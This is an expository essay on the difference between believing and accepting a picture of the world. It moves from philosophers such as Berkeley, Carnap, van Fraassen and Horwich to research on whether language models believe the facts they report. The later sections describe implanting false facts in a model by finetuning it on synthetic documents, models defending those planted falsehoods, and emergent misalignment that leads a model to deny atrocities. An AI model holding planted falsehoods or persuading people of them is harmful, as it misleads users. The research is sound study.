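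People were more likely to report a real pattern when it matched the one they were imagining. If the brain discounted what we deliberately imagine, the match should have made the pattern harder to detect. Dijkstra and Fleming concluded that the imagined and seen signals add together, and that we judge the combined signal to be real if it passes a "reality threshold". A strong enough mental image should then be indistinguishable from something we see.

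In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Dijkstra, Fleming and two colleagues looked for this process in the brains of 26 people. Participants searched for a faint pattern, which was present half the time, while imagining either the same pattern or a different one. When they vividly imagined the same pattern, they more often reported seeing it, even when the screen showed only noise. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, predicted these mistakes. It was stronger when people judged a pattern to be real, whether or not it was. Activity in the anterior insula and part of the prefrontal cortex varied with the yes-or-no judgement, which suggests that these regions compare the signal with the threshold.

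These results seem to fit Hume's view that what we perceive differs from what we imagine mainly in force and liveliness. But the participants were judging where a faint image came from, and strength is a useful clue only when there is little other evidence. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, which can follow the loss of eyesight, see detailed figures or patterns that are not there. The figures can look entirely real, but most people with the condition know they are hallucinating.

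### When the world feels unreal

Derealisation is nearly the reverse of this condition. People who experience it say their surroundings seem flat, foggy or dreamlike, or as if behind a pane of glass. Brief episodes are common, especially with exhaustion, panic or some drugs. When the feeling persists or recurs and causes distress, psychiatrists may diagnose depersonalisation/derealisation disorder, which affects about one or two people in a hundred. Depersonalisation is a similar sense of detachment from one's own body or thoughts.

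A diagnosis of depersonalization/derealization disorder under the American Psychiatric Association's manual *DSM-5* (2013) requires that "reality testing" remain intact, meaning that the person knows the world has not actually become unreal. People with the disorder typically say that things look *as if* they were unreal, and they still wait for a gap in the traffic before crossing the road. Many seek treatment because they are sure that something is wrong with their experience rather than with the world. Someone who sincerely concluded that the world no longer existed would have a delusion, as some people with severe depression do, and would need a different diagnosis.

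According to an influential proposal by the psychiatrists Mauricio Sierra and German Berrios, derealisation occurs when the brain suppresses emotional responses that normally accompany perception. In support of this, researchers have found that people with depersonalisation disorder sweat less than others in response to unpleasant pictures. If this explanation is right, a familiar kitchen looks the same as ever but seems strange because the person lacks their usual emotional response to it, while their information about the kitchen is unaffected.

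A person with derealisation still believes her kitchen is there, because she treats its existence as true. She can say what is in the cupboards, plans dinner around the kitchen, and says yes if asked whether it exists. The feeling of unreality may make her worry about whether anything is real, and for some people this worry becomes constant. But even they usually still rely on the kitchen floor to hold them.

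Derealisation is therefore a problem for Hume's theory if he meant liveliness as a feeling, because the feeling fades and the belief stays. A defender could answer that Hume used "firmness" and "steadiness" to mean an idea's influence on our reasoning and conduct. That would make his theory compatible with derealisation, but believing something would then differ from merely imagining it in how we use the idea rather than how vivid it is.

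## Can one rely on a picture of the world without believing it?

A child at a pretend tea party relies on the idea that the cups hold tea only while the game lasts, and she still believes they are dry. An AI that does not believe in an external world might have only one picture of the world and rely on it for every question. Philosophers use the word *acceptance* for relying on a claim or theory for some purpose, whether or not one believes it. They disagree about whether someone can accept a picture of the world for every purpose without coming to believe it.

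Ordinary acceptance has limits, and the limits show what a person believes. Engineers plan many spacecraft routes with Newton's mechanics, although they know it is not exactly true. They stop relying on it when they set the clocks on navigation satellites. Those clocks run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, a difference that Einstein's theory of relativity can account for and Newton's mechanics cannot. If engineers used Newton's mechanics for everything and never corrected it, it would be hard to say in what sense they disbelieved it.

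Several philosophers have argued that we can use a picture of the world while withholding some or all of the belief that seems to go with it. Asked how many electrons a helium atom has, all of them would answer "two", but they differ about what a person who gives that answer has to believe.

### Keeping the words without the metaphysics

In *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710), the Irish philosopher George Berkeley denied that matter exists. By "matter" he meant an unthinking substance outside all minds that supports the qualities we perceive. He held that we perceive only ideas and that ideas exist only in minds, but he insisted that the sun, rivers and stones were still as real as before. He took real things to be the perceptions that reach us in a steady order whether we want them or not, and imaginary things to be the fainter, less orderly ones we make up.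 He concluded that another mind, God, must produce the orderly ones. So Berkeley did believe in an external world, in the sense of something independent of himself, but he thought it consisted of minds.

On Berkeley's view, fire cannot strictly heat anything, because only minds make things happen. He agreed that people would rightly laugh at anyone who refused to say "fire heats" for that reason. He said we should "think with the learned, and speak with the vulgar", as followers of Copernicus do when they say that the sun rises. He thought we could keep any phrase that leads us to act as our well-being requires, even if it is false when taken strictly.

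The earth's motion was a harder problem for Berkeley. Astronomers had good evidence for it, but nobody perceives it, and Berkeley thought that unperceived motion does not exist. He answered that the claim is about what we would perceive. If we stood at a suitable distance from the earth and the sun, we would see the earth moving among the planets. We could translate the answer about helium in the same way. "Two electrons" would mean that if we keep adding energy to the gas, our instruments will register one change at about 24.6 electronvolts (a unit of energy) per atom, another after about 54.4 more, and never a third of the same kind.

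This translation is less natural than the one for the earth, because there is no place from which anyone could watch the electrons. Berkeley could have used his account of hidden mechanisms. He compared the parts of a machine to letters that combine into words, because we learn what to expect by studying the parts, and electrons might be signs of this sort.

Berkeley also allowed that people believe in matter in one sense, since they act as if something unthinking caused their sensations. But he denied that they hold a settled opinion that matter exists, because he thought those words had no meaning for anyone to have an opinion about.

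Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher of science, thought the claims on both sides of the dispute about the external world had no content. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), he argued that we need a linguistic framework to speak about any kind of thing, including rules for forming and testing statements about it. The everyday framework of physical objects lets us ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk, or whether King Arthur lived, and look for evidence. Carnap called these *internal* questions. An *external* question asks whether the whole system of objects is real. Carnap thought no evidence could settle it, because being real, in the scientific sense, means being part of the system, and the system is not part of itself.

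According to Carnap, the external question of whether the world of objects is real can only be understood as a practical decision about whether to use the framework. We can judge that decision by how well the framework serves our purposes, but the framework's success is not evidence that the world of objects is real. Adopting the framework does not give someone a belief in that world's reality, because in Carnap's view there is no such belief to have.

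The question about helium is internal. Carnap held that anyone who asserts that there are electrons must provide empirical evidence, and physicists have plenty. A physicist who follows Carnap therefore believes, in the ordinary sense, that a helium atom has two electrons, and sets aside only the external question. So Carnap's view is not an example of answering a question without believing the answer.

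Even that question is hard to avoid. Carnap conceded that "there are numbers" follows trivially from "five is a number". By the same reasoning, "there are physical objects" follows from "there is a piece of paper on my desk", so his physicist can say yes when asked whether there are any. Carnap also acknowledged in a footnote that the American philosopher W. V. Quine saw no sharp boundary between accepting a language and accepting an assertion. Physicists began to talk about electrons because of what they found in experiments, which looks more like coming to believe a theory than like choosing a vocabulary. Philosophers still dispute what a framework is. In *Carnapian frameworks*, Broughton (2021) discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a framework is just a natural language, such as English, and that an internal question is one asked in that language.

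If Carnap was right, a system that prints "nothing exists outside me" may not have made a claim at all, and the same is true of anyone who contradicts it. But a system that calls its surroundings a simulation could be making an ordinary internal claim, and there might be evidence for it, such as a glitch in those surroundings.

### Taking the theory literally

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), the Dutch-born American philosopher Bas van Fraassen takes "electron" to mean a particle too small to see, rather than translating talk of electrons into talk of perceptions. He asks only whether a scientist has to believe in electrons. His answer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, is that accepting a theory "involves as belief only that it is empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things and events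 is true, including those that nobody will ever observe.

A chemist who accepts atomic theory in this way says that helium has two electrons. She explains why the gas hardly reacts with anything by saying that two electrons fill its only occupied shell, and she uses the theory to plan her next experiment. She believes that every observable event involving helium will fit the theory, but she neither believes nor denies that electrons exist.

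For van Fraassen, something is observable if people could perceive it unaided from a suitable position. The moons of Jupiter qualify because an astronaut could go and look at them. An electron does not, because even in a cloud chamber (a container of vapour) we see only the trail of droplets it leaves. Critics object that this boundary is arbitrary, and ask why beliefs about a rock that nobody will ever see should be safer than beliefs about an electron.

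The boundary also limits how far the view can help an AI that does not believe in an external world. Van Fraassen's chemist believes in her laboratory, her balloon of helium and her colleagues. To get a system that withholds belief from all such things, we would have to move the boundary so that only the system's own inputs counted as observable, which van Fraassen did not propose. The system would then accept the harbour at Dover much as the chemist accepts electrons, and believe only that its inputs will continue as if there were a harbour.

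Fictionalists compare a theory to a story. "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" is false as a report about London but true according to Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, and people who discuss the stories rarely add "according to". A fictionalist about electrons can say "helium has two electrons" and mean only that it does according to atomic theory, which is true whether or not electrons exist. The German philosopher Hans Vaihinger, in *The Philosophy of "As If"* (1911), defended the deliberate use of ideas we know to be false, and he counted the atom among them.

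The American philosopher Hartry Field took a different part of the answer to be fiction. In *Science Without Numbers* (1980) he accepted electrons but rejected the number two. The sentence about helium gives him no trouble, because he can restate it without a number: the atom contains an electron, and another one, and no more. Most physics is much harder to restate, so he also tried to show that using mathematics is safe even if it is only a story. Let *N* be some claims about the physical world, stated without numbers, let *M* be the mathematics, and let *A* be another claim about the physical world that is also stated without numbers. Field argued that good mathematics is *conservative*, meaning that

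$$\text{if } A \text{ follows from } N \text{ and } M \text{ together, then } A \text{ follows from } N \text{ alone.}$$

The mathematics shortens the reasoning but adds no physical conclusions that don't already follow from *N*, so if *N* is true, using the mathematics cannot lead us to a false physical conclusion. A fictionalist about electrons has no such guarantee. Without electrons, atomic theory loses many of its predictions, so anyone who relies on those predictions has to believe that the theory is right about what we can observe. The fictionalist then has much the same beliefs as van Fraassen's chemist.

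### Horwich's objection

Horwich (1991), in *On the Nature and Norms of Theoretical Commitment*, argues that a scientist who is ready to rely on a theory whenever she predicts a result or plans an experiment already believes it. If he is right, nobody can do what van Fraassen's chemist is supposed to do, and the advice to use a theory without believing it is incoherent.

The argument relies on functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does. If a man keeps off the ice, warns his children about it and is surprised when a lorry drives across, we say he believes the ice is thin. We don't look for anything further in him that would be the belief. Suppose that the chemist relies on electrons in every prediction, explanation and decision. She risks her life on equipment that will kill her if the theory is wrong, and she is astonished when an experiment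 seems to contradict it. Everything that would lead us to say that someone believes in electrons is true of her. If she says she doesn't believe in them, we have good reason to think she is mistaken about her own mind.

It is hard to say what she could be lacking. Belief does not require a feeling of conviction, since people have no particular feeling about most of what they believe, and people with derealisation keep their beliefs about the kitchen even when it no longer seems real to them. She could also avoid the word "believe" and still believe, because people can misdescribe themselves.

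*Constructive Empiricism and Anti-Realism* makes the same point with two physicians, one who believes the accepted medical theory and one who is agnostic about it. They give a patient the same diagnoses, drugs and tests, and respond the same way to newly published experiments. The patient's health does not depend on which of them treats him, and he might be unable to tell them apart unless they started talking about philosophy.

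Horwich also considers an opponent who concedes that scientists believe their theories but holds that they have only practical reasons to do so, not evidence that the theories are true. He replies that the burden of proof lies with the opponent, whose only possible argument is that different theories can fit the same data, and he finds several faults in that argument. But this dispute is about whether the chemist's belief is justified, and her answer about helium could be true even if the belief were unjustified.

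### Can acceptance be total?

One defence of van Fraassen is to measure belief by degrees. *Acceptance without Belief* (1990) points out that he identifies belief with subjective probability, the degree of confidence a person gives to a claim. Horwich's charge would succeed only if accepting a theory required a high probability that the theory is true, and van Fraassen is not committed to that. Let *T* be the whole of atomic theory and *E* the claim that everything observable is as *T* implies. Since *E* must be true if *T* is, the laws of probability require only that

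$$P(T) \le P(E).$$

The chemist can therefore give *E* a probability of 0.99 and *T* a probability of 0.4 without contradicting herself. She is nearly certain of what her instruments will show but doubts that electrons are the reason.

This answers the charge of incoherence, but the 0.4 may have no effect on what she does. Her bets on instrument readings depend on how probable she thinks the readings are, and a believer in electrons could assign them the same probabilities. The difference would matter only if she cared about something she could not observe, and few people care about electrons for their own sake.

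Doubt about the external world has more effect than doubt about electrons, because people care about one another. Suppose a woman relies on the existence of Dover, the sea and her daughter purely to predict her own experiences. She has no reason to make a will, because it will take effect after her death, when she expects to have no more experiences to predict. If she makes one for her daughter's sake, she is treating her daughter as more than a device for prediction. If she gives her daughter's existence a probability of only 0.4, she should be willing to sacrifice less for her than a mother without such doubts would, other things being equal. Her doubt then affects what she does, so her acceptance is not total. If we remove every such difference, it is no longer clear what makes her probability 0.4 rather than 0.99.

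In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to think or do. A defence lawyer may believe that her client is guilty and still reason from his innocence throughout the trial. Cohen noted that we can choose what to accept but not what to believe. He also held that accepting some premises commits a person to accepting whatever she sees follows from them, whereas she may believe the premises without believing a surprising conclusion.

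The lawyer accepts her client's innocence only in court, and would not trust him with her own savings. If she also reasoned from his innocence everywhere else in her life, Cohen could still say that she did not believe in it, so long as she was not disposed to feel that it was true. But his disagreement with Horwich would then be largely about the word "belief", which Cohen applies to the disposition to feel that a claim is true and Horwich applies to using the claim in reasoning. Cohen's definition would also make whether a machine has beliefs depend on whether it can feel that anything is true.

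Cohen's point about the will suggests a better test, which is what would make the person stop. If someone offered you a million pounds to stop believing in the English Channel, you could not earn the money, because only evidence would change your mind. Someone who merely had a policy of reasoning as if there were a Channel could drop the policy for the money. Two people could rely on the Channel in the same ways all their lives and still differ in what would have made them stop. A functionalist can recognise this difference, because what would end a state is part of how the state works. Horwich could respond that the difference would also show in behaviour if anyone made the offer. That is true, but if no one ever does, a theory can guide everything a person does without her believing it.

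*On The Coherence of Instrumentalism*, a 1992 reply to Horwich, argues that Horwich's own concepts are enough to state his opponents' view coherently, so at worst they misuse ordinary words. If "belief" already covers any disposition to use a theory, they can pick another word for the attitude they withhold. But they still have to specify that attitude by naming either a choice it would affect or a reason for which the person would give up the theory.

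Even if scientists could accept theories without believing them, they may not do so in practice. In *Is Scientific Theory-Commitment Doxastic or Practical?*, Jones (2003) argues from evidence about current scientific practice that scientists believe their theories, despite finding several general reasons to expect that they commit only to acting in accordance with them.

If believing a claim means treating it as true when reasoning, answering and acting, Horwich is right about total acceptance almost by definition. His objection does not apply to the uncommitted system, because its acceptance is not total. The system uses its model of the tide to calculate 11:42, but not to decide whether to save a ship or to answer "Is there really a harbour at Dover?" The more engineers extended the system so that the model guided all its answers and choices, including those, the harder it would be to deny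 that the system believed in Dover. If the system said it did not, that would be one piece of evidence among many.

### What a child does not have to learn

In his last notebooks, published as *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein questioned whether most people ever acquire a separate belief in an external world. He wrote that children "learn to fetch books, sit in armchairs" rather than learning that books and armchairs exist (quoted in Moyal-Sharrock 2013, *Wittgenstein's Razor*). He also asked whether a cat knows that a mouse exists, a question the cat does not need to settle before chasing the mouse.

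Wittgenstein wrote that questions about existence, such as whether there are unicorns, come later. To ask them, a child needs some idea of how people find out whether a thing exists, and she learns that while taking armchairs for granted. Carnap also used unicorns, as an example of an internal question, which we settle by investigation. But Carnap described the framework of ordinary objects as something we could choose to give up, while Wittgenstein described a certainty that no one chose and that rests on no evidence. He compared such certainties to the hinges on which a door turns, because they have to stay in place for us to ask and answer anything else.

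Wittgenstein's readers disagree about what a hinge is. Moyal-Sharrock takes it to be a way of acting, like an instinct or a reflex. We can put it into words afterwards, as in "there are people other than me", but in her view the certainty did not start out as a sentence or any other content in the mind. In *Wittgenstein on Knowledge and Certainty* (2024), Moyal-Sharrock and Pritchard disagree about whether to understand hinges as propositions, meaning contents that could be true or false. They agree that Wittgenstein did not regard hinges as things we know.

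If Moyal-Sharrock is right, a child can answer "Where is the book?" correctly without ever having represented that books exist, and a machine may be able to do the same. The point applies less well to helium. A pupil may learn to draw two dots beside the symbol He before she wonders whether electrons exist, but physicists did ask whether they exist, as people ask about unicorns but not about armchairs, and settled the question by experiment.

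It also doesn't follow that a machine has what the child has. The child's certainty consists in reaching for the book, sitting down without checking the chair and crying when the milk is gone. A system that only calculates a tide and prints the result does none of this. The child doesn't need the sentence "Dover exists" because she already deals with things in these ways, whereas the system has neither the sentence nor the dealings. A robot that tied up boats at the quay would have some of these dealings, even if its programmers had stored nothing about whether the quay was real.

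## Do language models believe the facts they report?

A chatbot can give the time of high tide at Dover, plan a ferry crossing around it, and say yes when asked whether the harbour really exists. Unlike a program that only calculates tides, it has many of the dispositions that would lead us to say a person believed in Dover. But the same chatbot can play a sailor who thinks the sea ends in a cliff, and answer every question as that sailor would. To find out what it believes, if anything, we need a standard for belief in such systems and evidence about whether they meet it.

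### What a bare language model lacks

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob replies that he thinks it is Burundi. Alice then asks BOT, a simple question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. Bob knows that he is talking to a person and wants to tell her something. If she doubted him, he could look at a map or ask somebody else. BOT's language model has only produced words that are likely to come next, as it does with any text.

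A language model predicts likely next words, whether it is completing "The first person to walk on the Moon was" with "Neil Armstrong" or "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire". Readers know that the first sentence is about a real event and the second about a novel, but Shanahan holds that the model does the same thing in both cases. We can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but "twinkle twinkle little" doesn't state a fact that we could know. Shanahan concludes that, similarly, knowing "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

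This conclusion is about the bare model, the trained network on its own. Shanahan grants that it stores knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but an encyclopedia does not believe its entries. He argues that a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can revise them appropriately in light of evidence from the world. A larger system built around a language model might do this by regularly consulting a trustworthy reference work and correcting itself, or by forming hypotheses about a picture, checking them, and retraining the model to stop making statements that turn out to be false. Putting the model in a robot would also make it more like us, but Shanahan is cautious even about robots, because the models inside them learned language from text alone rather than by sharing a world with other speakers.

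When Shanahan wrote in 2022, few systems consulted outside sources, but chatbots now routinely search the web and run programs to check their work. By his standard, it now makes more sense to ask what such a system believes. But what it learns this way often doesn't last. A chatbot that reads a corrected tide table will use the new times for the rest of the conversation, but the model's weights stay the same, so the correction is lost unless the larger system stores it.

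Shanahan also claims that no mechanism a bare model uses to predict words can in itself be sensitive to whether the words are true. Herrmann and Levinstein reject this claim because a system may track the truth as a means to some other goal. Shanahan's own examples support their objection. A text about Armstrong is likely to go on to mention NASA, and a text about Frodo is likely to mention Tolkien, so a model that registered which of the two was fictional would predict both texts better. Experiments are needed to find out whether any model does this.

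### Four conditions for belief

We can often discover what people believe by offering them bets. Suppose Bob can win a dollar by betting either that Burundi is south of Rwanda or that Uganda is. If he prefers to bet on Burundi, he thinks it is more likely to be south of Rwanda. A language model cannot collect the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read and alter every number inside the model. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation that functions as a belief, and propose four conditions it should meet, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

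Herrmann and Levinstein's first criterion is *accuracy*. On questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the representation should mostly mark truths as true and falsehoods as false. An interpreter learning a stranger's language likewise assumes that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining. But accuracy is not enough. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell fitted probes to sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and the probes did well on new sentences of the same sort. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had apparently found something that accompanied truth only in sentences without a "not".

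*Coherence* requires the representation to respect logic and meaning. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also mark "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author" as true if it marks both parts as true. Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not represent it as both even and odd. However, many properties besides truth are coherent, including one that Herrmann and Levinstein mention, truth at some particular possible world. A representation of what is true in a complete and consistent novel would therefore pass the test as easily as one of what is actually true.

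*Uniformity* means that the model represents truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or people. If it represented truth in unrelated ways for arithmetic and geography, we couldn't use a probe fitted to sums to find out what it believed about Rwanda. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they include this condition partly for researchers' benefit, because a model could still track the truth using different representations for different subjects. They also report weak evidence that current models fall short of uniformity. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the internal pattern separating true from false seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

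The last condition, *use*, is that the representation must affect what the model does in the way a belief would. Suppose someone tells a model that it is raining and asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then find the activity that represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" and push it from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that representation to give its advice. In a simpler experiment of this kind, Marks and Tegmark altered the apparent truth signal and measured how this changed a model's verdicts on whether statements were true.

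The condition of use matters most for telling belief from supposition, because the uncommitted system could have an accurate, coherent and uniform model of the tide while only supposing that there was a tide. But use distinguishes the two only if researchers test it outside the original calculation, for example by asking the system whether to warn a ship.

### Truth or plausibility?

We can think of a model's internal activity for a statement as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A linear truth probe finds a direction in this space along which the true statements in its examples lie further than the false ones, then scores a new statement by its position along that direction. But true statements are usually also more plausible than false ones and more like what people write, so a probe that measured plausibility instead of truth would do well on most tests of truth.

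Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, studied how models represent plausibility itself. They used sentences describing four kinds of event:

- probable, such as chilling a drink with ice
- improbable, such as chilling it with snow
- impossible, such as chilling it with fire
- inconceivable, such as chilling it with yesterday

The sentences came in sets that differed only in one word or phrase. For each two categories compared, such as probable and impossible, the researchers recorded a model's activity at the full stop of each sentence, subtracted one recording from the other, and averaged the differences over many pairs of sentences. This gave them a direction in the model's activity that led from impossible events to probable ones. They then checked whether the more plausible sentence in each of a new set of pairs lay further along that direction.

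These directions also worked on different types of sentences, including some about people born with two wings. Some of the pairs were designed so that word association couldn't tell the sentences apart. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is nonsense even though microscopes are associated with research, while "funded by the traveler" is merely unlikely. In models with at least two billion weights, the directions classified the new sentences at least as well as the probability the model gave to the text, and often much better. In smaller models, they did worse. As models grew or were trained for longer, they first came to separate the inconceivable from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and last the improbable from the impossible, which young children also find hard.

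The directions also helped predict where people would disagree. In one set of examples, adults judged whether it was possible for someone to stay awake for various lengths of time. Lepori and colleagues predicted the share who would answer "possible" from the activity of the model Gemma-2-9B, and separately from the probability the model gave to each sentence.

| Staying awake for | People who answered "possible" | Predicted from internal directions | Predicted from text probability |
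|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

So models have internal information about which events could happen, not just about which sentences are common. They could use it to tell some fantasy from fact, although the evidence that these directions affect what models write is still preliminary. But this information makes the worry about truth probes more serious, because a probe could be detecting how plausible events are even if its designers had ruled out word frequency. A plausible event also may not have happened. For example, a model could represent it as plausible that a ferry left Dover at noon yesterday without believing that one did.

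### Implanting false facts

One way to separate truth from plausibility is to deliberately give a model a false belief and test how deeply the model holds it. In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims, mostly in the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Some were believable, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were absurd, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance rather than the square. For each claim, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, including its background and consequences.

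They compared three methods. The simplest was to write twenty persuasive prompts for each claim and use the most effective one. Another was to edit the parts of the network associated with a fact, which worked poorly throughout. The third was synthetic document finetuning. A language model wrote about 40,000 documents, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages, treating the claim as true in all of them. The researchers then finetuned the model they were studying on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and another precaution, the model tended to bring up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

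Slocum and colleagues use the term *belief depth* for how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned normally. They measured how widely the model applied the claim, how well the claim survived scrutiny, and how the model represented it internally. One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how widely a model applied it, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models given the claim in a prompt and models finetuned on it both tended to give answers consistent with 450°F.

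Prompted and finetuned models responded differently when the researchers challenged the false claims. The researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked the models to find the error in a passage that assumed the false claim, and had another language model argue against the claim over four turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while finetuned models usually kept it unless it was absurd, and often tried to persuade the other model. Letting finetuned models reason for longer made almost no difference. In one case, a model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

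The prompted model resembles Cohen's defence lawyer, who accepts her client's innocence only in court. The model relied on the claim for tasks the prompt seemed to cover, but dropped it when the researchers asked what was actually true. The finetuned model is a better candidate for belief. Horwich's argument implies that it would believe the 450°F claim if it relied on that claim in every task and defended it against every challenge.

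Some finetuned models were less consistent. One used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a passage containing it. Similarly, a student may use a formula all term and realise it is wrong only when an examiner asks whether it is, though we might then hesitate to say she had believed it.

The internal evidence is harder to interpret. In both prompted and finetuned models, ordinary truth probes gave high scores to all but the most absurd false claims, and low scores to the truths those claims replaced. So the probes did not distinguish claims a model would abandon from claims it would defend. They may have been detecting what the model was treating as true in that context, rather than what it would hold to be true if pressed.

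Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a stricter test. They implanted twenty false claims and twenty true ones in a smaller model, trained new probes to pick out the false ones, and tested each probe on a claim that its training examples had not covered. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most believable ones, including all those about events after the model's original training. Linear probes could not distinguish how the model represented these claims from how it represented genuine knowledge.

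When the researchers examined one of the stricter probes, they found that it relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may have represented some implanted claims more as suppositions than as facts. But the probe also relied on features for how normal a text seems, and the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. Slocum and colleagues point out that a model might believe a claim but represent it differently because it learned the claim from odd documents. Their documents presented every claim as true, so the results don't show what finetuning on text marked false would do.

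### Playing Darwin

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether language models can speak as characters whose beliefs they do not share, as actors can. The models played ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five general types from past eras. The study compared false statements that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

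A detailed prompt was enough to produce the character. When asked for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and most important person, the model answered in character 100% of the time, as judged by a second model. Yet prompting had little effect on how the model represented the truth of the character's beliefs. The probe scores of false statements the character would have believed fell less than those of other false statements, but they did not move into the range of true ones.

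The researchers also finetuned Llama 3.3 70B on 300 questions and answers for each character. On a scale where 0 is the average probe score of false statements and 1 is the average for true ones, finetuning raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers then wrote one of these false beliefs into the conversation as the model's own answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model defended the false claim 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true statements that the character would also have believed. It often withdrew the false claim while staying in character. As Darwin, for example, it admitted that he might be wrong about the aether.

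For comparison, the study included models with *emergent misalignment*. This happens when finetuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice or insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Sturgeon and colleagues also tried a more thorough method of character training, in which the model learns from a written description of the character's outlook and then from its own reflections in that role. The results for Llama were as follows:

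| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuning on a character's answers | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows of the table cover different subjects, which may explain some of the difference between them. The first two rows concern outdated beliefs, such as belief in the aether. The shift of 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people who committed them, and the percentages beside it come from a wider set of false statements. The amount of training alone does not explain the difference, because characters trained with the same method and on as many examples as the misaligned models still showed smaller effects.

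Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that ordinary role-play selects a character the model can already portray, while emergent misalignment changes the model's own view of the world. Thorough character training falls between the two. After this training, the model was 37.5 percentage points more likely to deny modern facts that its character could not have known.

They acknowledge that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is, rather than belief. One of their figures supports this concern. After the lighter finetuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43, but finetuning had contributed only 0.05 of that, so these falsehoods had apparently started more than a third of the way from false to true. We would expect this if the probe partly measured plausibility, since the aether sounds like physics and many books discuss it. The shifts in score are more informative than the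 scores themselves, because training doesn't change a statement's wording. The probe scores were also weakly related to behaviour. Claims that scored well above average were defended about 27% of the time, compared with 7% for those well below it.

The prompts in this study barely changed the probe readings, whereas those that Slocum and colleagues used made false claims register as true. This may be because a persuasive case for baking cakes at 450°F makes a claim about real cakes, while an instruction to be Darwin in 1882 only asks the model to play a role and doesn't dispute the facts about light. If so, models can distinguish what is true from what is true within a role, and a prompt can affect either one. Neither team tested this explanation, and the studies also used different claims and probe methods, which could account for the different results.

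### Reporting data the model may not believe

A person can accurately read out a statement they think is nonsense, and a useful question-answering system might have to do the same. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on this. They started with facts about Czech and Slovak life, which models are less likely to have memorised than facts about places like London, and broke each fact into short entries, such as the name of a battle, the word "date" and a year. They made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and fictional versions by using invented names. The models then had to turn the entries into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

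Another language model, Kimi K3, rated each result from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it conveyed the entries. On average, counterfactual entries scored only 0.049 points lower than factual ones. Even that may overstate the gap, because Kimi gave higher ratings than human raters did, especially to factual entries. The gap was 0.177 points when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge, but its ratings agreed much less with the human ones.

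There were a few clear conflicts. When the entries dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the correct year, 1620, despite instructions to keep every value exactly as given. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because he had not been born yet.

The small gap tells us little about how a model would report something it firmly rejected, because the models seldom had much disbelief to overcome. Kochelka and colleagues also asked them to classify each set of entries as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best model was right 54.2% of the time, and the smallest ones did hardly better than the roughly 33% expected from guessing. Some of the errors may have been confusions between counterfactual and fictional entries, but many were not. Gemma 4 31B, one of the better models, labelled 55% of the inputs factual when only 36%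 were. A model that takes a false date for a true one has no reason to change it when reporting it.

The task also did not require the models to assert anything. In Frege's terms, they had to express a thought and could leave open whether it was true. The result is therefore some evidence that a system could answer questions without believing the answers, though it covers only questions whose answers are already in the prompt.

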